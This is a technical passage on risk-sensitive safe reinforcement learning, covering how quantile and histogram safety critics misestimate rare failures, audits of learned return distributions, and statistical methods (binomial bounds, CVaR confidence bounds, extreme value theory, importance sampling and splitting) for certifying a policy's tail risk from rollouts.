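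*An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2024) studies this build-up for discounted sums of rewards, and the same argument applies to the discounted minimum margin. Each rounding moves the quantiles by at most (b − a)/(2N) on average, where a and b are the lowest and highest possible margins, and each backup multiplies the existing error by γ. The total error is therefore at most (b − a)/(2N(1 − γ)). For margins between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.1 with 1,000 outputs. With 32 outputs it is 3.1, which exceeds the range of margins and so guarantees nothing. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) finds that the error may fall more slowly with N when rewards are unbounded and heavy-tailed, which is a weak reason to clip the margin at both ends.

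In an example from Rowland and colleagues, a system moves at random between two states, one with a reward of 2 and the other with a lower reward, with γ = 0.9. A critic with two quantiles assigns probability one half to a discounted total of 20, which would require the system to stay in the better state forever. This happens because the target for that state's upper output is computed from that same output, and the targets for the other outputs then depend on it. With 100 outputs, one is still 20, but the rest fit well. In the robot example, the lowest output copies the lowest output of the next safe state in the same way, so failures never affect it.

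This loss occurs only at steps where the next state is random. If the next state is certain, N equally likely outcomes remain N equally likely outcomes after the minimum with l(x), so no rounding is needed. A quantile critic therefore works best when only a few steps are random, and a small risk that recurs at every step is about the worst case for it.

### Fixing the margins instead of the levels

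A histogram critic fixes a list of margin values in advance and learns a probability for each. For the robot, the values −1 and 1 are enough. If p is the probability of −1 at the next safe state, the update gives 0.005 + 0.995p, and 100 updates from p = 0 give the correct 39 per cent. Small probabilities accumulate because the critic averages them without rounding.

A histogram blurs the size of the margin. When a target falls between two fixed values, the usual update splits its probability between them while preserving the mean. With values at −0.1 and 0.1, a margin that is certain to be 0.02 becomes a 40 per cent chance of −0.1, so a safe state looks dangerous. Rowland and colleagues point out that this spreading continues with each backup, even in a deterministic system, and suggest quantiles for systems that are mostly deterministic.

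The designer can avoid the spreading for the undiscounted minimum margin by including zero among the fixed values and rounding every l(x) down to one of them. This rounding never changes whether a state counts as safe or failed. Later backups add no error because the minimum of two fixed values is also a fixed value. The discounted safety Bellman equation brings the spreading back, because its weighted average usually falls between fixed values. The version that samples whether the episode ends avoids this problem.

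### How a small error grows in the tail

Let e(τ) be the error of the learned quantile at level τ, and let δ be the root-mean-square of e over all levels. The error of the learned CVaR is the average of e(τ) over the levels below α. An average is never larger in size than the root-mean-square over the same levels. Those levels make up only a fraction α of the total, so their mean square can be as large as δ²/α, which happens when the error is zero everywhere else. Hence

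| learned CVaR_α − CVaR_α(M) | ≤ δ/√α.

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, prove this for cumulative costs. Their proof uses only the two quantile functions, so it applies unchanged to minimum margins. A δ of 0.05 allows a CVaR error of 0.16 at α = 0.10 and of 0.5 at α = 0.01. The worst case, a critic that has learned all the common outcomes but missed a rare failure, is plausible.

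A designer who knew δ could allow for it by requiring a learned CVaR of at least δ/√α instead of zero. Keswani and colleagues derive the equivalent adjustment for costs but don't apply it, because computing δ requires the true distribution. They take their critic's low training loss as evidence that δ is small.

I don't think a low loss shows that δ is small. In the robot example, the critic with 32 outputs has an average quantile loss of only about 0.005, because just one transition in 200 contradicts its predictions. Its true δ at the start is 2√0.39, or about 1.26, on a scale where safe and failed trajectories are 2 apart. The loss compares the critic's prediction with its own prediction one step later, so it stays low even when both predictions leave out every failure.

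The margin quantile has no such bound at a single level. If the true failure probability is 0.051 and the critic has learned 0.049, the critic's 5 per cent quantile is 1 instead of −1, although δ is only 0.09. The CVaR at the same level is off by 0.04.

Tail errors also take longer to correct. Near the correct quantile, each update removes, on average, a fraction of the error equal to the step size η times the density of targets there. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2026) includes this density in its account of how fast a critic's earlier errors shrink. If the targets have an exponential lower tail with a scale of 1 foot, the density at level τ is τ per foot. With η = 0.01 and fixed targets, an error at the median then halves in about 140 updates, while an error at the 1 per cent quantile takes about 6,900.

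### Too few failures to learn from

Suppose a well-trained policy fails once in 1,000 trajectories of 100 steps. One stored transition in 100,000 enters the failure region, so a random batch of 256 transitions includes one about once every 390 updates. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) report in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* that, as the policy improves, the stored data drift towards safe behaviour and the critic can forget failures it had learned to predict.

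Methods that improve the CVaR by following its gradient also have little data to learn from. Luo and Delage explain that these methods sample a batch of trajectories and learn only from the worst fraction α. At α = 0.10, a batch of 20 trajectories provides two to learn from, while at α = 0.01 it takes 100 trajectories to provide one.

Even the bad trajectories in a sample may contribute nothing to the gradient. Each is weighted by its distance below the sample quantile, which is zero if they are all equally bad. With margins of −1 and 1, this happens whenever the policy fails more often than α, because the worst α fraction then consists entirely of −1s and the quantile is also −1. The gradient is therefore zero exactly when the policy's failure rate is too high. Margins that measure how severe each failure is break most of these ties.

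### An audit of learned distributions

How wrong are trained critics in practice? Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, compared them with the truth state by state. The agents played Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. There were 33 of them, with three kinds of critic:

- QR-DQN, a quantile critic, here with 51 outputs
- C51, a histogram critic
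- IQN, a network that takes the quantile level as an input and so has no fixed lowest level

The critics predicted returns, which are discounted sums of rewards. The simulator can restart from a saved state, so Prasad could run 2,000 rollouts for each of the agent's two best actions at 49 states per agent.

The audit tested only predictions of a risk trade-off, in which neither of two actions is better at every quantile. The size of a trade-off is the average absolute gap between the two actions' quantiles minus the absolute difference between their means. A predicted trade-off was refuted if the critic's estimate of its size exceeded the rollout estimate by more than sampling error could explain.

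The rollouts refuted between 40 and 95 per cent of the strongest 2 per cent of predicted trade-offs, depending on the critic and the game. They confirmed none at any of the 1,617 states audited. In some Breakout states, the ball was already lost and all 2,000 futures gave the same return, but the critic predicted two wide distributions that crossed.

The refutation rate needs careful interpretation because only large predictions can be refuted. Prasad therefore shuffled the QR-DQN predictions at random among each agent's audited states and repeated the test. Rollouts refuted 81 per cent of the strongest shuffled predictions and 79 per cent of the strongest real ones, so the placement of the critics' strongest warnings was no better than chance.

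The same method passed a test with a known answer. In a ten-step corridor, the agent chose between a sure reward and a visible coin toss with the same mean. The audit confirmed a trade-off at 97 per cent of the states, and choosing actions by the critic's CVaR gave the safer one almost every time. So a quantile critic can learn risk when its observations clearly show that risk.

In practice, a controller that picks actions by CVaR needs the critic to identify the right action. Prasad checked QR-DQN's choices at α = 0.10 in heavily flagged states where the rollouts were enough to determine which action was safer.

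| Game | States | Safer action chosen by CVaR | Safer action chosen by mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 27 | 81% | 44% |
| Seaquest | 35 | 34% | 63% |
| Asterix | 27 | 52% | 48% |

The samples are small, but the results vary enough to be worrying. Prasad found nothing a user could observe that would distinguish the good case from the bad one.

In Breakout, more training raised the score from 8.6 to 14.4 but didn't lower the refutation rate, which was 81 per cent after 500,000 steps and 83 per cent after 3 million. Agents trained to maximise the CVaR at α = 0.25 had refutation rates of 88 to 98 per cent. Averaging five critics lowered the rate from 95 to 57 per cent in Asterix but only from 100 to 98 per cent in Seaquest. Rescaling the predictions to fit held-out rollouts reduced the refutations only by shrinking the predictions until they contained no real trade-off.

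These results apply only partly to critics of the minimum margin. The two best actions in the games differed little in risk, so the audit mostly caught false alarms and provides little evidence about how often a critic misses a rare failure. The cause that Prasad proposes does apply. All three kinds of critic made errors, which suggests that the cause is learning from their own predictions while the policy keeps changing, rather than limited resolution. Critics of the minimum margin learn in the same way. Unlike critics of returns, they have targets that never exceed l(x), so their outputs can't settle above the present margin, but they can still miss a failure further ahead.

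Prasad initially made two mistakes that could recur when the audit is repeated on margins. Copying a simulator also copies its random number generator, so every supposedly random rollout replayed the same future and all predicted risk looked false. Later, with only 200 rollouts per action, chance differences between samples looked like real trade-offs, and the test appeared to confirm two thirds of the predictions.

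### Tails that better critics did not fix

A policy's tail can stay bad for reasons unrelated to the critic's accuracy. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the actual tails of trained policies in Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robots. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, each violation at a step adds 1 to the episode's cost, and the cost limit is 25. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes and averaged the costs of the ten highest-cost episodes.

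Five standard methods that limit the mean cost all failed this test on three navigation tasks, with tails 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. CPO's mean cost on the PointGoal1 task was 19, within the limit, but its worst tenth averaged 139.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stronger approaches in 38 training runs on two of the tasks. The first used a critic with 32 quantiles of the cost. The second, which was the closest to the minimum margin, learned the maximum over time of a violation indicator. The third gave the policy its remaining cost budget as an input, and the fourth set the penalty from the worst recent episodes. None of the 17 configurations measured on PointGoal1 brought the tail within the limit. As the penalties rose, the robots stopped reaching their goals, and the cost in the worst tenth of episodes was still above about 130.

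The results differed on four locomotion tasks, where a violation means exceeding a speed limit. The main method, OQ-SAC, uses three critics with 16 quantiles each and penalises the average of the four worst. It passed on every training seed in three tasks and on four of five seeds in the fourth. But a variant that penalised the mean of all 16 quantiles also passed on every seed in the two tasks where it was tested, so passing did not depend on the tail estimate.

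The results suggest that a tail is controllable when safe and productive episodes are common. OQ-SAC was safe in every HalfCheetah episode, with a high return, but on the navigation task PointButton1 only 7 per cent of its episodes were both safe and productive. Frequent safe episodes aren't sufficient to control the tail. In one run with two hazards, 94 of 100 episodes stayed within the limit, but the worst ten averaged 116, so the six that exceeded the limit averaged at least 177.

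These results all concern total costs, which don't record how deep a violation goes, and a tenth of episodes is not a rare tail. The study also doesn't compare the critics' predictions with the measured tails, so we can't tell whether the 32-quantile critic's predictions were wrong on the navigation tasks, or were right and no better policy was attainable. The second possibility is at least as serious for minimum margins, because a single violation already counts as failure.

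### Showing the critic more failures

The most direct way to handle scarce failures is to replay them more often. Ju and colleagues keep safe and unsafe samples in separate buffers and draw 80 per cent of every batch from the unsafe one. Their critic predicts whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay up over a short horizon. Under random pushes on flat ground, it predicted falls 30 steps ahead on average, against 12 for a predictor modelled on an earlier method, SafeFall. On uneven ground the figures were 25 and 17. It also flagged more safe episodes as unsafe, 7 per cent against 2 on flat ground. The two predictors differ in their labels, loss and number of networks as well as their sampling, so the comparison doesn't show what the buffers contribute.

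Replaying failures more often than they occur distorts the predicted probabilities. Suppose 1 per cent of all samples are unsafe, and consider a state whose failure probability is also 1 per cent. A classifier trained on batches with 80 per cent unsafe samples will predict an 80 per cent failure probability for that state. The output still ranks states by danger, but a designer can't compare it with α because it no longer estimates the true failure probability. Dividing the predicted odds of failure by 396, the factor by which the sampling raised them, would correct the estimate.

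A quantile critic has no such shortcut, so the correction must be applied in the loss. Tetteh and Fleming draw a quarter of each batch from the 10 per cent of stored transitions with the highest cost. If the rest comes evenly from the whole store, costly transitions appear 3.25 times as often in the batch as in the store, and the others 0.75 times as often. An action that leads to a costly step 5 per cent of the time then appears to do so 19 per cent of the time. Dividing each sample's loss by 3.25 for costly transitions and by 0.75 for the others removes the bias. They describe no such weights, and they did not turn off the oversampling in either of their component tests.

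The bias arises because the rule selects transitions by their outcome. Replaying whole failed trajectories also selects by outcome, so it has the same bias. A rule that selects only by starting state and action, such as replaying every transition that begins within a foot of the pond's rim, needs no correction because it does not change the distribution of next states given that state and action.

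A sampling rule can't add failures that the robot has never had. If the replay buffer holds ten failures, sampling them more often only repeats those ten. A simulator can produce new failures by drawing harsher disturbances, and the loss can then weight each trajectory to correct for how much the simulator changed its probability. Luo and Delage mention a cross-entropy method of this kind and note that it requires the designer to control at least part of the environment's randomness.

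### Using the trajectories that went well

Luo and Delage add a quantile gradient to the CVaR gradient so that fewer trajectories are wasted. Raising the quantiles below α also raises the CVaR, and a learned quantile function lets every trajectory contribute to the quantile gradient, including the ones that went well.

They tested the combined method on three tasks, with ten seeds each and 20 trajectories per update. In a maze where the shortest path crosses a cell with a very noisy reward, the plain CVaR gradient at α = 0.10 never learned a reasonable policy, because the tail was flat. The combined method quickly learned to take the longer, safe path. In a lunar landing task at α = 0.20, it was the only method that came close to always landing on the side without noise. It also learned to balance a pendulum while keeping out of a noisy region. They leave open whether the updates converge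 in general.

These tasks add noise on every visit to the risky region, so bad outcomes are common. The experiments support the claim of faster learning at α of 0.10 or 0.20. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 trajectories is a different problem, because the quantile function must be fitted to the same few examples.

### Finer levels and longer targets

A designer can capture rarer failures without adding outputs by placing more of the quantile levels in the tail. Rowland and colleagues show that even spacing gives the best bound on the average error over all levels, but a CVaR test uses only the levels below α. Suppose 16 of the 32 outputs cover the lowest 5 per cent and the other 16 cover the rest, with each output weighted by the width of its interval. In the robot example, the reported failure probability then rises to 5 per cent within eight backups. It stays there because the next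 level is near 8 per cent and each backup adds less than half a percentage point. The critic never reports the true 39 per cent, but it correctly rejects the policy at any α up to 0.05.

Longer targets are another way to address the rounding problem. The algorithm takes the smallest margin over n real steps and uses the critic's estimate only for what comes after, so small risks add up over those n steps before any rounding. With 32 evenly spaced outputs, the robot's reported failure probability is 34 per cent for n = 10 and 41 per cent for n = 25. The classifier of Ju and colleagues takes its labels from rollouts alone, which requires a fixed horizon. They found that 25 steps worked better than 50, because the 50-step horizon made the critic harder to train and too cautious. With longer targets, the stored steps must also come from the current policy, or the critic learns the margins of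 a policy that the robot no longer follows.

Keswani and colleagues protect the policy from a wrong critic in another way. They base the weight of the safety penalty on the CVaR of recent episodes' actual costs and use the critic only to guide the choice of actions. Their method had the lowest mean cost in seven of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but they used α = 0.50 and reported mean costs, so the result doesn't show how well the method prevents rare failures. Recent episodes are also a weak signal of such failures. Tetteh and Fleming's version of the idea uses the last ten episodes, and if one episode in 100 fails, those ten contain no failure 90 per cent of the time.

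## Estimating the tail from independent rollouts

A tester can evaluate a fixed policy without trusting the critic that produced it. The tester runs the policy n times with fresh disturbances and records the minimum margin M of each rollout. These values are independent draws from the true distribution of M, so standard statistical methods apply.

### Counting rollouts

Suppose every rollout stays at or above some margin m, for instance zero. If the true probability of falling below m were ε or more, this would happen with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. Once that number is no greater than δ, the tester can state with confidence 1 − δ that the probability is below ε. Solving for n gives

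n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the tester needs 2,995 rollouts. At this confidence the count is roughly 3/ε, so certifying a failure probability ten times smaller takes about ten times as many rollouts. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 per cent has a smaller effect, increasing the count only to 6,905.

The tester doesn't have to choose m in advance. *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2022) uses the same count to show that, with confidence 1 − δ, the lowest margin among the n rollouts is a lower bound on the margin quantile at level ε.

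The test can allow a few failures. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, describe the standard calculation, binomial tail inversion, which finds the largest failure probability at which k or fewer failures in n rollouts would still have probability δ. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the tester can allow one failure in about 4,740 rollouts, or two in about 6,290. The tester has to fix the number of rollouts beforehand, because adding rollouts after each failure until the policy passes raises the chance of accepting a bad policy above 5 per cent.

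Retraining after a failed test causes the same problem. If a designer tests 20 policies in turn, each with a failure probability of exactly 0.001, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Dividing δ by 20 corrects for this and raises the required number of rollouts to 5,989 per policy.

### Why the CVaR needs a known worst margin

No such count exists for the CVaR, because its value depends on how deep the unseen failures are. An unseen outcome with probability p and depth B lowers the CVaR by about pB/α. Suppose α = 0.05 and all 2,995 rollouts have a margin of 1 foot. The policy may still have a bad outcome that occurs once in 2,000 trajectories, which the rollouts would miss 22 per cent of the time. The same sample is consistent with a true CVaR of 0.98 if the margin in that outcome is −1, −0.01 if it is −100, and about −9 if it is −1,000.

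A bound that allows any distribution therefore needs a known worst margin, −a. Physical limits sometimes supply one. Otherwise the tester can clip the margin, counting everything below −a as −a. The certificate then covers only the clipped margin, whose CVaR may be higher than the true one. Lindemann and colleagues consider clipping unrestrictive in most applications, because a margin below −a is a violation anyway. That reasoning holds for the failure probability but not for the CVaR. Clipping at the top is safe, since it can only lower the CVaR.

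Akella and colleagues derive a bound from the lowest observed margin, m₁. With confidence 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε of outcomes lies below m₁, and none lies below −a. At worst, the tail then consists of a fraction ε at −a and the rest at m₁. Their bound, which they write as an optimisation over two variables, simplifies for ε < α to

CVaR_α(M) ≥ m₁ − (ε/α)(m₁ + a).

The bound suits small samples. As n grows, ε can shrink, but the lowest sampled margin keeps falling too, so the bound approaches the worst outcome the policy can produce instead of its CVaR.

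Bounds that use the whole sample do approach the CVaR. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality implies that, with confidence 1 − δ, the observed fraction of rollouts below a margin understates the true probability by at most

h = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

at every margin at once. Thomas and Learned-Miller based a CVaR bound on this in 2019, and Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, rewrote it in a more readable form. For margins and h < α it is

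CVaR_α(M) ≥ (1 − h/α) · Ĉ − (h/α) · a,

where Ĉ is the sample's CVaR at level α − h. In effect, the bound fills a share h of the probability with the worst possible margin and the rest of the tail with the worst observed outcomes.

Suppose margins must lie between −3 and 1 foot, 1 per cent of the rollouts have a margin of −0.5 feet, and the rest have a margin of 1 foot. At α = 0.05, the sample CVaR is 0.70 feet. The table gives the 95 per cent lower confidence bound on the true CVaR.

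| Rollouts | Thomas and Learned-Miller | Brown | Threshold fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2.40 | −1.86 | −0.25 |
| 10,000 | −0.28 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

The third column uses Brown's 2007 bound, which subtracts √(5 ln(3/δ)/(αn)) times the range of the margin from the sample CVaR. Adding a negligible random amount to each margin satisfies the theorem's requirement that the distribution be continuous. Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound is looser than Brown's here, because its error grows like 1/α as α shrinks, while Brown's grows like 1/√α. Pariente and Indelman, however, describe Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound as the tighter of the two.

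The last column uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula with a threshold s that the tester fixes before running the rollouts. Any s gives a lower bound on the CVaR, so only the mean shortfall below s remains to be bounded. The empirical Bernstein inequality, which Dietrich and colleagues use for a different purpose, bounds such a mean from above by

sample mean + √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7W ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

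where V is the sample variance and W is the largest possible value. With s = 1, only 1 per cent of rollouts have any shortfall, so V is small and the bound is tight. A poor choice of s loosens the bound without invalidating it, and a separate pilot batch can suggest a good one.

Looser bounds remain in use because they are simple. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026), on planning when the controller cannot fully observe the state, corrects the sample CVaR of the cost at each of T steps by the range of the cost times √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))/α. It replaces δ by δ/T so that all T bounds hold simultaneously.

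### Tests on simulated robots and cars

Akella and colleagues tested their bound on three simulated wheeled robots, which had 30 seconds to reach their goals while staying at least 0.15 metres apart. The margin of a successful run was the smallest separation minus 0.15 metres, and the margin of a failed run could not fall below −0.1. As printed, the goal condition takes a maximum over the robots, so one robot at its goal would be enough. The text describes a condition on all three, which requires a minimum.

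For α = 0.1, ε = 0.02 and 95 per cent confidence, they needed 149 rollouts. The bound is then 0.8m₁ − 0.02, so the robots pass the test CVaR ≥ 0 if the worst of the 149 runs has a margin of at least 2.5 centimetres. In 50 repetitions, the bound never exceeded a reference value from 20,000 rollouts.

Lindemann and colleagues bound both the quantile and the CVaR of a temporal-logic margin. Since the distance to the nearest violating trajectory is hard to compute, they replace it with a simpler formula that never exceeds it and is negative for failed runs. They compared six paths for a delivery robot when the locations of two forbidden regions were uncertain, using 15,000 samples and 99 per cent confidence. For the fourth path at α = 0.025, the bounds on the quantile were 0.086 and 0.182, so the path passed the quantile test. The bounds on its CVaR were −0.13 and 0.384, so the CVaR test was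 inconclusive.

Lindemann and colleagues then tested four neural-network steering controllers in the driving simulator CARLA, running each one 1,000 times through a double left turn. The margin was 2.25 metres minus the car's largest distance from its path, clipped to the range −1.25 to 2.25. One controller, trained to imitate an expert, stayed within the 2.25-metre limit in 97.5 per cent of runs. Its quantile at α = 0.15 was between 0.168 and 0.258. The bounds on its CVaR at the same level were −1.436 and 2.354, an interval wider than the range of possible margins, so the 1,000 runs gave no information about the CVaR. They dropped the CVaR from the remaining comparisons.

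The quantile was still informative. A controller built on a learned barrier function had a better mean than the imitator but a worse quantile, because its tail was longer. That tail came from the first ten seconds of driving, after which the controller stayed within the limit in every run.

The paper's quantile bound also uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which is loose in the tail because it allows the same error at every level. With 1,000 rollouts and 99 per cent confidence, the printed formula allows an error of 0.051, so it cannot certify anything at α = 0.05, although the paper lists a value there. Binomial tail inversion can certify a bound at that level, because the imitator's 25 failures in 1,000 rollouts put its failure probability below 4 per cent at the same confidence. The difference grows for rarer failures. At α = 0.001 and 95 per cent confidence, the inequality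 needs about 1.5 million rollouts to certify anything, while binomial tail inversion needs 2,995.

### Extrapolating the tail

These bounds are loose partly because they allow a tail of any shape. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small observations, assumes a shape and extrapolates. The tester picks a low margin u as a threshold and counts the k rollouts that fall below it. For most common continuous distributions, the depth below a sufficiently low threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

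P(u − M > y, given M < u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ describes how deep a typical excess is, and the shape ξ describes how fast the tail thins out. The tail is exponential in the limit ξ = 0, ends at a finite depth if ξ is negative, and is heavy if ξ is positive. For α below k/n, the fitted curve gives

q = VaR_α(M) ≈ u − (σ/ξ) [ (αn/k)^(−ξ) − 1 ],

CVaR_α(M) ≈ q − (σ + ξ(u − q)) / (1 − ξ).

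The second formula needs ξ < 1, since otherwise the average depth is infinite. Suppose 100 of 1,000 rollouts fall below u = 0.5 feet, and the fitted scale is 0.3. The next table extrapolates to α = 0.0005, which corresponds to half a rollout of the 1,000.

| Shape ξ | Quantile | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.73 | −0.89 |
| 0 | −1.09 | −1.39 |
| 0.1 | −1.60 | −2.16 |
| 0.3 | −3.40 | −5.50 |

With 100 excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so an estimate of 0.1 is consistent with every row. The estimated CVaR could be too high or too low by a factor of more than two.

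Arsenault, Wang and Chapman (2022), in *Toward Scalable Risk Analysis for Stochastic Systems Using Extreme Value Theory*, applied the method to much smaller samples. They estimate a cost's upper-semideviation, which is the expected amount by which the cost exceeds its mean, counting only the worst fraction α of outcomes. If the quantile that marks off this fraction is at least the mean, the upper-semideviation equals α times the difference between the CVaR and the mean, so the semideviation and the CVaR can be computed from each other given the mean. They assume that the samples are independent, that their suitably rescaled maxima converge in distribution, and that ξ < 1.

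Arsenault and colleagues drew between 20 and 99 samples from six known distributions, 10,000 times for each sample size, and set α = 0.01. On average, the extreme value estimator had a smaller error than the usual empirical estimator for small samples, but the empirical estimator was better once the sample was large enough. They conclude that extreme value theory extrapolates well from fewer than 50 samples. However, they placed the threshold near the 90 per cent quantile of the cost, so each fit used only two to nine excesses.

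The comparison also favours their method. The empirical formula gives each of the largest samples a weight of 1/m, where m is the sample size, although the worst 1 per cent of outcomes should have a total weight of 0.01. With 20 samples, the largest alone gets a weight of 0.05, which is five times too much. This excess shrinks as m approaches 100, which may explain why the empirical estimator then performs as well as theirs.

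Their real example uses monthly overflow volumes from Canada's combined sewers for March to June of 2013 to 2017. They treated these 20 values as independent and identically distributed, while acknowledging that climate trends make this doubtful. Their extreme value estimate of the upper-semideviation was 0.23 million cubic metres and their empirical estimate was 0.59 million, so they infer that the empirical estimator may overstate the risk. But with a weight of 0.01 on the largest month, the empirical estimate from the same data is at most 0.12 million, about half the extreme value estimate.

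Their estimate of the CVaR, the average of the worst 1 per cent of months, is about 38 million cubic metres, while the largest month in the data was at most about 27 million. The true CVaR may well be that high, but the estimate depends on a shape parameter ξ of 0.87 fitted to two excesses, and the formula divides by 1 − ξ, or 0.13.

Troop, Godin and Yu (2019), in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*, made a fairer comparison by using the average of the observed tail as the baseline. They used α = 0.001, up to 5,000 samples from three families of distributions, and an automatic test to choose among 50 thresholds. For most settings, the extreme value estimate was less stable than the sample average at small sample sizes and more accurate at larger ones. They discarded fits with a shape parameter ξ above 0.9, because dividing by 1 − ξ can make the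 estimate very large. So the method seems to help when the sample contains enough moderately bad outcomes to fit a curve but too few from the target tail to average, and the case for using it with 20 observations is weak.

Minimum margins often violate the assumptions behind fitting a smooth curve to the tail. If the tester clips margins at −0.1, or the simulator stops at the moment of contact, all the deeper failures get the same value, which a smooth curve cannot represent. Margins that are always 1 or −1 have no tail to fit. The physics may also change at the boundary. For example, when a pond overflows, the water spreads over the street, so a curve fitted to levels below the rim would overstate the depth of a flood.

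A failure mode absent from the data is more dangerous. A thousand ordinary storms may give an excellent fit to the pond's response to rain but no information about a blocked outlet. Troop and colleagues note that their confidence interval ignores the error in the assumed tail shape, so it is not a certificate.

### Producing more failures

A tester who controls the simulator can also make failures more common. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) distinguishes importance sampling, which changes the probabilities in the model, from importance splitting, which restarts the runs that come closest to the event of interest.

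Importance sampling weights each rollout by its original probability divided by its altered probability. Summing the weights of the failed rollouts and dividing by n, the total number of rollouts, gives an unbiased estimate of the original failure probability. Averaging the product of each rollout's weight and its shortfall max(s − M, 0) over all n rollouts estimates the mean shortfall needed for the CVaR.

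Large weights are the main danger. If the altered model makes some kind of failure a thousand times rarer than it really is, most samples will not contain it, and a rollout that does will have a weight of 1,000. Dietrich and colleagues prevent this by drawing a fraction λ of the samples from a region where they expect failures and the rest from the original distribution, so no weight exceeds 1/(1 − λ). The empirical Bernstein inequality then applies with W = 1/(1 − λ). The printed theorem mistakenly extends the square root over the last term, but the proof has the correct form.

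They sample starting states. A statistical model trained on simulated runs locates the failures, which in both of their examples cluster near the edge of the set of starting states. One example is a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables that must stay within a band of heights. With a million samples, λ = 0.15 and δ = 10⁻⁶, importance sampling gave an upper bound of 0.0138 on the failure probability, and ordinary sampling gave 0.0143. The true value, estimated from 100 million samples, was about 0.0137.

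With λ = 0.15, even perfect knowledge of the failure region would reduce the variance at most fourteenfold at this failure probability. The bound would then exceed the true value by about 0.0002 on average, so luck or rounding accounts for a small part of the reported result. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs, the maximum reduction is almost 18,000-fold, but the failure region is much harder to find.

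In the other example, where one car brakes behind another, the gap between the importance sampling bound and the true value shrank roughly as 1/n, compared with 1/√n for ordinary sampling. This faster rate cannot last, because it requires a variance near zero and the samples from the original distribution keep the variance above zero. The last term of the bound, which shrinks as 1/n, dominates only until the sample is large.

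When the randomness comes from disturbances during the run, the weights compound from step to step, as do errors in the disturbance model, and can become very large. Mixing whole trajectories instead of individual steps limits the weights. The tester simulates a fraction 1 − λ of the storms with the original weather distribution from start to finish, so again no weight exceeds 1/(1 − λ).

Splitting keeps the simulator's original probabilities. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) explains the basic version, in which the tester sets a series of levels leading to failure, for example margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 feet. The simulator saves its full state whenever a run first reaches the next level. The tester then starts a new batch of runs from the saved states, with fresh random numbers, and counts how many reach the level after that. The estimated failure probability is the product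 of the fractions of runs that reach the next level at each stage. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) notes that this estimate is unbiased under ideal independent sampling.

Suppose the water reaches each of four levels with probability 0.1, given that it has reached the one before. The failure probability is then 0.0001, so 4,000 ordinary rollouts would probably contain no failure. Four stages of 1,000 runs each estimate this probability with a relative error of about 19 per cent, if every saved state at a level is equally dangerous. Ordinary sampling would need about 280,000 rollouts for the same accuracy. The stages also give P(M < m) at each level m, and the area under these probabilities up to a threshold s is the expected shortfall in the CVaR formula.

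*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* emphasises that the efficiency of splitting depends strongly on the levels. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* includes an adaptive version that sets the levels during the run by keeping a fixed fraction of the trajectories, those that have advanced furthest. The current margin may also be a poor measure of progress towards failure. For example, two cars driving side by side have a small margin but little risk, while a car approaching a queue at speed may be about to crash even though its margin is large. A learned safety critic can rank such states better. Its errors do not bias the estimate, but if it ranks the states leading to some failure as safe, most estimates will be too low and a rare one will be far too high.

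Runs restarted from the same saved state share a history, so the tester can't treat them as independent when computing a confidence interval. Repeating the whole procedure several times and comparing the results avoids this problem. Splitting also requires randomness during the run, because if all the randomness lies in the starting state, runs restarted from the same saved state are identical.

### Simulators and starting states

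Every guarantee so far applies to the distribution that produced the rollouts. A simulator's distribution may differ from the real one, and Pariente and Indelman extend their bound to this case. If, for every margin, the real probability of falling below it exceeds the simulated probability by at most g, the tester replaces h with h + g.

In the earlier numerical example with 10,000 rollouts, g = 0.01 lowers the bound from −0.28 to −1.08. Even with unlimited simulation, the bound would be −0.10, so the policy could never pass the CVaR test at zero. The tester also has to justify the value of g. Verifying a gap of 0.01 with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality takes about 15,000 real trials, and a tester who has that many can use them to bound the real margin directly.

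Starting states raise a similar problem. Akella and colleagues draw them uniformly from the permitted region, and Dietrich and colleagues certify an average over a chosen distribution. Suppose a robot always fails from one corner that makes up 0.05 per cent of the region and never fails elsewhere. It has a good chance of passing the test with 2,995 rollouts, and the certificate that its failure probability is below 0.001 is correct for uniformly drawn starts. But if the robot starts each day from a charging station in that corner, it will fail every day.

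The risk-sensitive safe set requires a separate statement about each starting state. The infinite-horizon study of the two stormwater tanks used a grid of 3,111 pairs of water levels. Certifying a failure probability below 0.001 at every pair, with 95 per cent confidence overall, would require 11,033 rollouts without a failure from each pair, or about 34 million in total. Extending the result to water levels between the grid points would require a further argument about how quickly the failure probability can change with the starting level.
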